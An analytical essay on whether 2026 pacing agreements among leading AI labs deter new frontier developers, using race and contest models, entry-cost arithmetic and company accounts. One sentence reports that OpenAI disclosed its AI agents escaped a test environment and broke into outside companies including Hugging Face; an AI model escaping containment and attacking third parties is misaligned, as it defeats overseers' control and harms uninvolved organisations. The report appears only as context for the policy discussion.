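# Does Collaboration Among Established AI Labs Deter New Developers?

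## The question and the terms it depends on

A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also cooperate on some safety matters, and in September 2026 the heads of four of them publicly backed a slower pace of development. Such cooperation could make it harder or easier for a new developer outside the group to catch up, or make little difference. Whether it makes the world safer is a separate question, because having more developers compete does not necessarily increase the danger.

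### What counts as entry

Frontier development means building general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist. An incumbent is a developer already at or near that level. An entrant is a developer below that level that is deciding whether to try to reach it. Most new AI companies are not entrants in this sense. A firm that sells a legal assistant running on Claude or ChatGPT is a customer of the incumbents, and a slowdown affects it mainly by making it wait longer for the next model. Much the same is true of a firm that adapts an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Hundreds of such firms could open in a year without adding any frontier developers, so counting start-ups is a poor way to test whether an agreement deters entry.

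People draw the line between incumbents and entrants loosely. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of "frontier AI companies", include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and the programmer Simon Willison also lists Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Both companies are much younger than OpenAI. Whether they count as incumbents or entrants depends on whether one looks at their staff and money or at the models they have released.

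The line also matters for law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier. As UA.News pointed out in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he did not specify an amount of computing power or a level of capability, and left the threshold to a regulator, whose choice will decide whether start-ups and open-weight developers must comply. A low threshold adds to the costs of every company working toward the frontier, while a high one lets a company get close to it before the rules apply.

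A developer deciding whether to enter weighs the entry cost against the prize. The entry cost is the unrecoverable spending needed to reach the frontier. The prize is the extra profit or power that goes to the developer that comes out ahead. If, hypothetically, the entry cost is $10 billion and the prize is worth $100 billion, entry is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is better than one in ten. An agreement deters entry when it makes entry no longer worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise have entered, whether or not its members intended that.

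### Why a race can cut spending on safety

The usual explanation comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. Testing a system, studying its likely effects and holding back a release all take time and money. If coming first is more profitable than coming second, a company that cuts its safety work improves its expected position at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all have done so, each is roughly where it would have been had everyone been careful, but the systems are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer the careful outcome but none can reach it alone. The paper's argument draws on a formal race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

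They also wrote down when caution is rational for a company facing one rival. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival being careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do. It should be careful when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

The inequality gives five ways to encourage caution: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared gain (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from cheating (a lower *c*), and a worse outcome when everyone cheats (a lower *d*). Rearranged, it reads *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). If cheating has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so that *c* exceeds *a* and *d* exceeds *b*, no level of trust can satisfy the inequality, and only a change in the payoffs will help. If *a* exceeds *c*, enough trust will satisfy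 it.

Drug companies also race, and Askell and colleagues asked why this does not lead them to neglect safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive in that industry. These incentives can fail. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The argument also depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues cited research suggesting that latecomers often do better.

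They added that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If so, an entrant has to aim for the level the incumbents will have reached by the time it enters, which is one reason their pace matters so much to it.

### From the OpenAI Charter to the calls for pacing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of work on artificial general intelligence would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues developed that worry into an argument and recommended joint research, more openness to outside scrutiny and rewards for high safety standards. They stated explicitly that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research.

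Slowing down was a separate idea, and for years it was less popular among developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change of mood to a series of disclosures in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause and reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which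 hosts AI models.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, because, they said, each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and none of them had asked any company to slow down yet.

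The requests grew more direct in September. On the 3rd, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They thought coordinated pacing was likely the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Three days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

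Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. By pacing he meant slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work has time to keep up, without halting training. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
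- Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded but did not endorse it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over what they called an illegal agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, as Koenig reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced that it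 had, on its own, put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors.

### Entry and danger are separate questions

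Much of the public argument about these proposals conflates whether an agreement among incumbents reduces entry with whether less entry reduces danger. An agreement that shuts out new developers harms competition, but it may not make catastrophe less likely. Even if races among many developers are dangerous, a particular agreement may not reduce the number of developers. The September lawsuit reportedly rests on a different claim, that slower progress lowers the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

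The 2019 paper supports both answers to the question about danger. Askell and colleagues held that close front-runners make the collective action problem worse, and an entrant that catches up adds another close front-runner. But they wrote in a footnote that if the first company could keep future competitors out, its market incentives to develop responsibly would probably shrink, though not disappear. They did not weigh the two effects against each other, and they listed the number of developers among the factors later research should vary.

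No formal model found so far combines cooperation among incumbents, free entry and a risk of catastrophe. Any overall answer therefore has to combine a result about entry with a result about races, and combining them is an inference even when both results are well supported.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Partial cooperation is an agreement that covers only some developers, or only some of what they do, while they keep competing. The effect on an outsider depends on which part of its situation the agreement changes.

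- The incumbents' pace: the endorsements of 12 September 2026 are the nearest thing to an example, although they were public statements and no signed agreement has appeared.
- The incumbents' joint research strength: in its Charter OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to the goal first and to help it instead, a promise missing from its newer principles, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.
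- The rules everyone must meet: six companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord have agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
- Access to models and inputs: members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security holes in critical infrastructure, get exclusive use of its Mythos Preview model, according to a blog post, AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

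Real arrangements mix these. Glasswing's members also share technical information, which adds to their research strength. A rule can also have two effects. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the 2019 paper, points out that when firms must meet a standard before they can sell at all, careful firms have little to fear from careless ones. Its example is the European ban on lead solder in electronics. The same requirement also makes entry harder for every newcomer, and the more the standard costs to meet, the harder entry becomes.

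### Two opposed intuitions

Many critics of pacing believe that a group of incumbents will protect itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that wealthy companies can afford regulatory costs that would put a new company out of business. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei wants to set the pace of a race his own company is winning. China Daily described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been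 drafted before the guest list is announced", as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

These critics have a point about the companies' motives, but those motives don't establish what effect the companies' actions have. UA.News quotes an opposing view from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place before a wary public.

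The opposite view is that established labs leave room for outsiders when they agree to slow down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America cannot pause because the Chinese will not, Axios reported. Nolan describes the same fear inside the companies, that a lab that slows down will lose ground to less cautious rivals. This fits ordinary economics, in which sellers find it easier to sell when others restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of this kind. But Bessent was talking about China, which already has strong developers. His argument applies to a company that has yet to build a frontier model only if that company can afford to take advantage of the slowdown.

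The two intuitions can both be right, since the first is mostly about rules and access and the second is about pace. Amodei's second step includes both common standards and limits on speed. The standards would increase what an entrant must spend, while the limits would narrow the gap it has to close. How much they narrow it depends on how long they last and who follows them. Anthropic's six-week delay would reduce a twelve-month gap with Anthropic by about a ninth, but it wouldn't reduce the gap with other labs. Even a ninth is a slight overestimate, because Anthropic kept its smaller research projects running during the delay.

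## How a new developer decides whether to enter

Cutting a ninth from a twelve-month gap brings in a new developer only if that developer was already close to entering. It should enter if

*w*·*Π* + *B* > *F*,

where *w* is its chance of winning, *Π* is the prize, *B* is what it earns at the frontier even if another developer wins, and *F* is the entry cost. The prize comes on top of *B*, so a winner gets both. The earlier rule that entry needs better than a one-in-ten chance is this condition with *B* set to zero.

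*B* should include only what entry adds. A company that would otherwise sell products built on an incumbent's model has to subtract the profit those products would have made. *B* is large if customers like to keep a second or third supplier, and close to zero if nearly all of them move to the best model.

A start-up gets the entry cost from investors, a large technology company can take it from the profits of its other businesses, and a state-backed developer gets it from taxpayers. Those putting up the money don't all value the same bet equally. Under the condition, a one-in-eight chance of $100 billion is worth $12.5 billion. That valuation suits a fund that spreads its money over many companies better than a company that would go bankrupt if it lost. Investors who already own shares in the incumbents have another reason to refuse. Some developer will win the prize whether or not the entrant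 joins, so the entrant's expected winnings come out of the incumbents'. An investor with equal stakes in the entrant and all the incumbents would pay the entry cost without increasing their own expected winnings.

### From months behind to a chance of winning

Calculating *w* requires a contest function, a formula that converts developers' arrival dates into their chances of winning. A developer arrives when it completes an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the logit, a standard contest function. Each developer has a weight of exp(−0.075 × *T*), where *T* is the month it arrives, and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

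Each developer's chance of winning depends only on the differences between arrival dates, so delaying everyone equally changes nobody's chances. The 0.075 is the contest sensitivity per month. At zero, the winner would be random regardless of arrival dates, and at a very high value, the first to arrive would almost certainly win. At 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

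Suppose three incumbents are level and an entrant is 12 months behind them. Counting months from the incumbents' arrival, each incumbent has a weight of 1 and the entrant has a weight of exp(−0.9), or about 0.407. The weights total 3.407, so the entrant's chance is 11.9%. With a prize of $100 billion, that chance is worth $11.9 billion, which exceeds the $10 billion entry cost, so the developer enters even if *B* is zero. Its entry lowers each incumbent's chance from 33.3% to 29.4%.

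Gan fixes the number of labs and asks how fast each of them will go. The comparison with an entry cost is an addition to that model, and the dollar amounts are invented. The expected gain of $1.9 billion is also small enough that modest changes reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Entrant's chance | Value of that chance | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | $11.9 billion | Yes |
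| Entrant 6 months behind | 17.5% | $17.5 billion | Yes |
| Entrant 18 months behind | 8.0% | $8.0 billion | No |
| Four level incumbents | 9.2% | $9.2 billion | No |
| Sensitivity of 0.01 | 22.8% | $22.8 billion | Yes |
| Sensitivity of 0.096 | 9.5% | $9.5 billion | No |

With the other numbers unchanged, the developer enters if it is less than about 14.6 months behind. A second developer that is also 12 months behind would enter too, since each of the two would have a 10.7% chance, but a third would not.

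Gan calibrated the sensitivity of 0.075 rather than estimating it from market data. The calibration assumes that three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and that racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. It then finds the sensitivity that makes racing that fast rational for the labs. The two alternative sensitivities in the table come from Gan's own variations on these assumptions. If the dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the sensitivity is 0.096. If the risk is 25%, Gan's figures imply a sensitivity of only about 0.01, because labs facing less risk need a smaller prize to race. The example can therefore show whether a change encourages or discourages entry, but it is poor evidence that a real developer a year behind would enter.

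The decision may depend even more on *B*, the amount each surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times *B*. If the prize were $100 billion, *B* would be about $33 billion, so even a developer certain to lose would profit from paying $10 billion to enter. A late fourth lab might keep much less than the three labs in the model, but entry is much more attractive if losing labs can make a profit.

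### Why fear of catastrophe may keep nobody out

A developer may enter a race even when it could end in disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

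She was explaining why firms keep racing. A newcomer differs from them in one respect, which is that it has not yet spent the entry cost. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe and *D* the developer's loss if it happens, and set *B* to zero. Entering is worth (1 − *q*)·*w*·*Π* − *q*·*D* − *F*, and staying out is worth −*q*·*D*. The difference is

(1 − *q*)·*w*·*Π* − *F*.

The size of the disaster doesn't affect the developer's decision, because the developer suffers the same harm whether or not it enters. The probability of disaster does affect the decision, because a prize is worth less if the winner may not survive to enjoy it. In the example, entry is no longer worthwhile once *q* exceeds about 16%.

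Even that deterrent may disappear. The calculation assumes that a developer that stays out still has its $10 billion after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would make the money worthless, the entry cost, like the prize, matters only if no catastrophe happens. Then *q* also drops out of the decision, and the developer enters exactly when it would have entered without any danger. The risk of extinction therefore deters a purely commercial developer less than the risk of a disaster it could survive.

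Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a similar argument about deployment. Two developers each decide whether to deploy a powerful system first. If the system is safe, with probability *π*, the leader gets most of its value *V*. If not, both suffer the loss *D*. When the winner takes everything, the leader's payoff is *π*·*V* − (1 − *π*)·*D* − *I*, where *I* is the cost of deploying, and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)·*D*. The loss again cancels out of the comparison, so leading beats following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. But the leader expects to gain overall only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)·*D*)/*π*. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", leading beats following even though the leader expects a net loss.

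Suppose a system is worth $100 billion, costs $10 billion to deploy and has a 90% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $20 billion and the follower $100 billion, so both would rather lead, even at a loss. A larger disaster widens the range of system values for which this is true, because it raises the value at which deployment is worthwhile without changing the value at which leading beats following.

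Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. He also mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. An entrant falls between the two models because its rivals have started racing but it has not.

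The argument holds only if the risk is the same whether or not the developer enters. If entry raises the probability of catastrophe by *e*, the entrant bears an extra expected loss of *e*·*D*. In the example, the developer otherwise expects to gain $1.9 billion. If it values the disaster at $1 trillion, it should stay out if its entry adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. If it counts only $50 billion of its own assets, its entry would have to add about 3 points to deter it. In Gan's baseline, a fourth racing lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, so the increase may not be negligible.

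A new developer can add risk by doing dangerous work itself or by making the established labs hurry. The second effect could be large if the labs had agreed to hold back and dropped the agreement when a new rival appeared. In that case, staying out would avoid some risk, so the argument that a developer may as well join is weaker than it would be if the labs were already racing as fast as they could.

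Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest because it substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, partly by making nuclear conflict more likely and partly by making technical safety research less likely to succeed. This argument is stronger for a great power, whose choice can change the whole race, than for one more company that is a year behind.

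A rule can also restore the deterrent. Tan proposes making developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. Only the developer that deploys can lose the collateral, so the potential loss does not cancel out when a developer compares deploying with not deploying. Newcomers would also have to raise the money for the collateral, which is another obstacle to entry.

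### Why only the strongest may take part

In the logit contest even a very late developer has some chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a much harsher result for weaker teams. In their model every team pays for its own research, win or lose, and the winner takes a prize worth 1. With two teams, team *i*'s chance of winning is

*a*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ / (*b*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ).

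Here *x*ᵢ is the team's research effort, *x*ⱼ is its rival's, *a*ᵢ is the highest chance its technology allows, and *b*ᵢ measures how difficult the research is for the team. If each unit of effort costs *c*ᵢ, the team breaks even when the two teams' combined effort equals *a*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, which Naudé and Dimitri call the competition coefficient.

In the model, each team wants the best possible chance of winning as long as it does not expect to lose money. This fairly describes a founder who wants to win and investors who want their money back. The stronger team raises its effort until its expected profit is zero. By then the combined effort exceeds the weaker team's coefficient, so the weaker team would lose money on any effort and stays out. With more than two teams, only those tied for the highest coefficient can take part.

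Suppose the prize is $100 billion and each dollar of effort costs a dollar. The stronger team has a maximum chance of 80%, the weaker one 70%, and *b* is $10 billion for both, so their coefficients are $70 billion and $60 billion. The stronger team spends $70 billion. The weaker team would then get back less than 88 cents for each dollar it spent, so a fairly small difference in ability keeps it out entirely.

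The result changes if the stronger team maximizes profit. With no rival, it would spend only about $18 billion, which leaves plenty of room for a weaker team that mainly wants to win. So exclusion depends on the leader being willing to spend nearly everything it expects to gain. If it spends less, whether for profit or because of an agreement, a new developer may be able to enter.

Naudé and Dimitri also considered a second prize for a useful but not dominant system. This prize makes participating teams invest more, but the weaker team stays out unless the prize raises its coefficient to at least the leader's. In the simple entry condition, by contrast, money for a non-winner (*B*) always encourages entry, because that condition holds the incumbents' efforts fixed.

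Naudé and Dimitri predicted that few teams would compete, and put the number of serious contenders at about half a dozen. As evidence, they pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning. Their prediction of a small field looks reasonable today, but the patent figures poorly predicted which companies would be in it. OpenAI was not among the three, and Anthropic did not yet exist.

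### Laggards who give up

Economists have studied the same problem in patent races since the 1980s. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start can drive out rivals. If progress depends only on spending, and each firm can see how far the other has got, the leader can match any increase in the follower's spending and still finish first. The follower sees this and quits, and the leader no longer has to hurry. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival.

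Whether a small lead is decisive in this way depends on whether the follower can leapfrog the leader with a single discovery. A developer with an untried training method might hope to do that, but one that plans to repeat the incumbents' work a year later with less money has little reason to expect it.

When progress is uncertain, followers tend to reduce their effort rather than quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and that both efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro found much the same in a two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987). Kassab and Xie found some experimental support in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025). They paired people at random in a laboratory patent race, and average effort was highest when the two were tied.

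These results show a weakness in the numerical example, which assumes that the incumbents don't respond to the entrant. The entrant stays out if it expects them to extend their lead by another three months. In Gan's baseline, going from three racing labs to four shortens the race by 3.4 months, from 18 to 14.6. If the incumbents sped up by that much and the entrant could not, it would be 15.4 months behind, with a chance of about 9.5%, and would lose money on average. The incumbents can keep it out without speeding up in advance if it believes they would speed up once it entered, which is harder to believe if they have promised not to.

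### Reasons other than profit

Some people start AI companies because they distrust the existing ones. Tan cites Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Founders' public statements are weak evidence of their motives, since professing distrust of rivals also helps attract staff and money. But the motive is plausible, and it means that fear of catastrophe can lead someone to enter.

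Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". In Tan's formula, it equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the developer's perceived safety advantage, which is its own chance of building a safe system minus its rival's. With a loss of $1 trillion and an advantage of one percentage point, the premium is $10 billion, assuming that going first stops the rival from deploying. An entrant with an 11.9% chance of winning has only that chance of replacing a less careful winner, so its premium is about $1.2 billion. This is small compared with the entry cost, but it can decide a close case. A founder 18 months behind, who would stay out if only money mattered, would enter if she believed her company was 2.6 percentage points more likely than the incumbents to build a safe system.

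She should also count the danger that her own entry adds. If that is 0.2 percentage points, it costs $2 billion on the same valuation, more than the premium for being one point safer in the 12-month case. Founders may overlook this cost or overestimate how careful they are. If several founders each believe they are the safest, most of them are wrong. The most frightened founders also have the strongest incentive to enter.

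Governments have their own reasons to pay for a developer that investors would reject. Naudé and Dimitri noted that the Chinese government directly supported AI and aimed to lead the world in the field by 2030. A government that wants a domestic developer for independence or military power may count simply having one at the frontier as a large *B*, in which case the chance of winning matters little.

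An agreement among incumbents can weaken distrust as a reason to enter, if outsiders find the agreement credible. A founder who is convinced that the incumbents have become more careful has less reason to compete with them for the sake of safety, but one who sees the agreement as a cartel still has that reason.

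## What it costs to reach the frontier, and who has done so

A founder who enters out of distrust has to pay for the same chips and researchers as one who enters for profit. The $10 billion cost in the running example is invented, but company accounts published in 2026 allow a rough check on it. The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public.

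### One training run and a year at the frontier

People often equate the cost of a frontier model with the cost of its final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. His figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power and spending in AI, and include energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

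Even a billion-dollar training run would be a small part of a developer's total cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. In 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek put the cost of the final run of its V3 model at $5.6 million. Many people took this for the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

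Staying at the frontier costs far more. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Shane Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, calculates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, after subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper limit for free users. That was more in six months than OpenAI spent on research computing in all of 2024. Anthropic's total computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The annual rate had grown about ninetyfold in under three years.

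At Anthropic's first-half rate of spending, $10 billion would cover about ten months of training, research and internal use. That is plausible for one serious attempt, but too low for a developer that has to keep up for several years. The $100 billion prize is probably too low as well. Before the share sale, reports put Anthropic's likely value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Market value is a poor measure of the prize, because it includes profits the company would make even without winning. But if the entry cost and the prize were both ten times larger, a developer that earns nothing by losing would still need better than a one-in-ten chance of winning to justify entering.

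Only money that an entrant can't get back counts as an entry cost. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build, but a developer that drops out can rent its chips to someone else. SpaceXAI, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, rents out chips while still competing. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. As long as chips are scarce, an entrant can therefore recover much of what it spends on them. It would recover much less in a slump, when other failed developers would also be trying to rent out their chips. In either case, it can't recover what it spends on salaries and failed experiments.

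### Chips, power and the wait for them

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5 billion worth at short notice. Anthropic told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, and named it as the main cause of a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

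If a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue has to pay a premium for chips at short notice, a newcomer probably will too, unless it waits. In the example, entry stops being worthwhile at about 14.6 months behind, so a developer already 12 months behind would no longer find entry worthwhile after waiting three months for chips.

The long contracts may also deter entry by making entrants more likely to believe that incumbents would respond to their arrival. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. When a rival appears, a company in that position has little reason to leave chips idle and strong reasons to cut prices and keep its customers. The contracts are also a risk for Anthropic. Amodei has said that being wrong by a year about the growth of demand could bankrupt the company.

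Chips are scarce, but the incumbents don't hold all of them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Supply is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips equal in computing power to 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind's entire stock at the end of 2025 was equal to between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100s. However, Anthropic has leased some of this new hardware in advance, for about $161 billion.

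A newcomer may have to rent its computing power from a competitor. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Both companies, like Microsoft, also rent it chips, resell Claude and offer competing models. Developers in China also struggle to get enough advanced chips. Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

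Lenders offer incumbents good terms. In one deal, a special-purpose company borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and Broadcom backed most of the debt. Campbell Hutcheson studied Anthropic's expansion in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier computing. But a developer without revenue or a chipmaker to guarantee its debts could not borrow on those terms.

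### Staff, data and customers

In its 2024 study, Epoch found that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Incumbents can pay more than a start-up can, but can't stop their researchers from leaving. Former OpenAI executives founded three competing labs: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

AI may be changing how much staff matter. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). It told investors that its gains compound because each version of Claude helps build the next. If so, an incumbent's lead partly sustains itself. An entrant can buy access to Claude, but not to unreleased versions, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones. The claim about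 compounding calls for some caution because Anthropic made it while selling shares.

Some developers ignore those terms. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives a follower data it would otherwise have to produce itself. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including labs that trained on Claude's answers. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so rivals paid only part of that amount.

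Labs use revenue from current customers to develop their next models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partner fees. It spent more than that remainder on research. In the third quarter, it took in $17 billion and had $17.5 billion in operating expenses, although $2 billion of those expenses were a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that reached the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats OpenAI's figures as reported rather than filed.

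These accounts are relevant to *B*, what a developer earns at the frontier if it doesn't win. Gan's baseline sets *B* at a third of the prize. If two of the most successful developers roughly break even or lose money while they compete, a fourth or fifth developer that arrives late should not count on earning that much until the race slows.

Newcomers can now find customers more easily because they can sell through the big cloud companies' marketplaces without building their own sales force. Hindustan Times reported that such sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. But the cloud companies charge a fee, and Anthropic warned investors that these companies could favor their own models.

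### Why catching up gets cheaper while leading gets dearer

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Published estimates of this algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ because some measure the computation models need to predict text equally well, while others measure the computation needed to reach the same score on tests of useful skills. The latter also include gains from better training data and from learning from stronger models.

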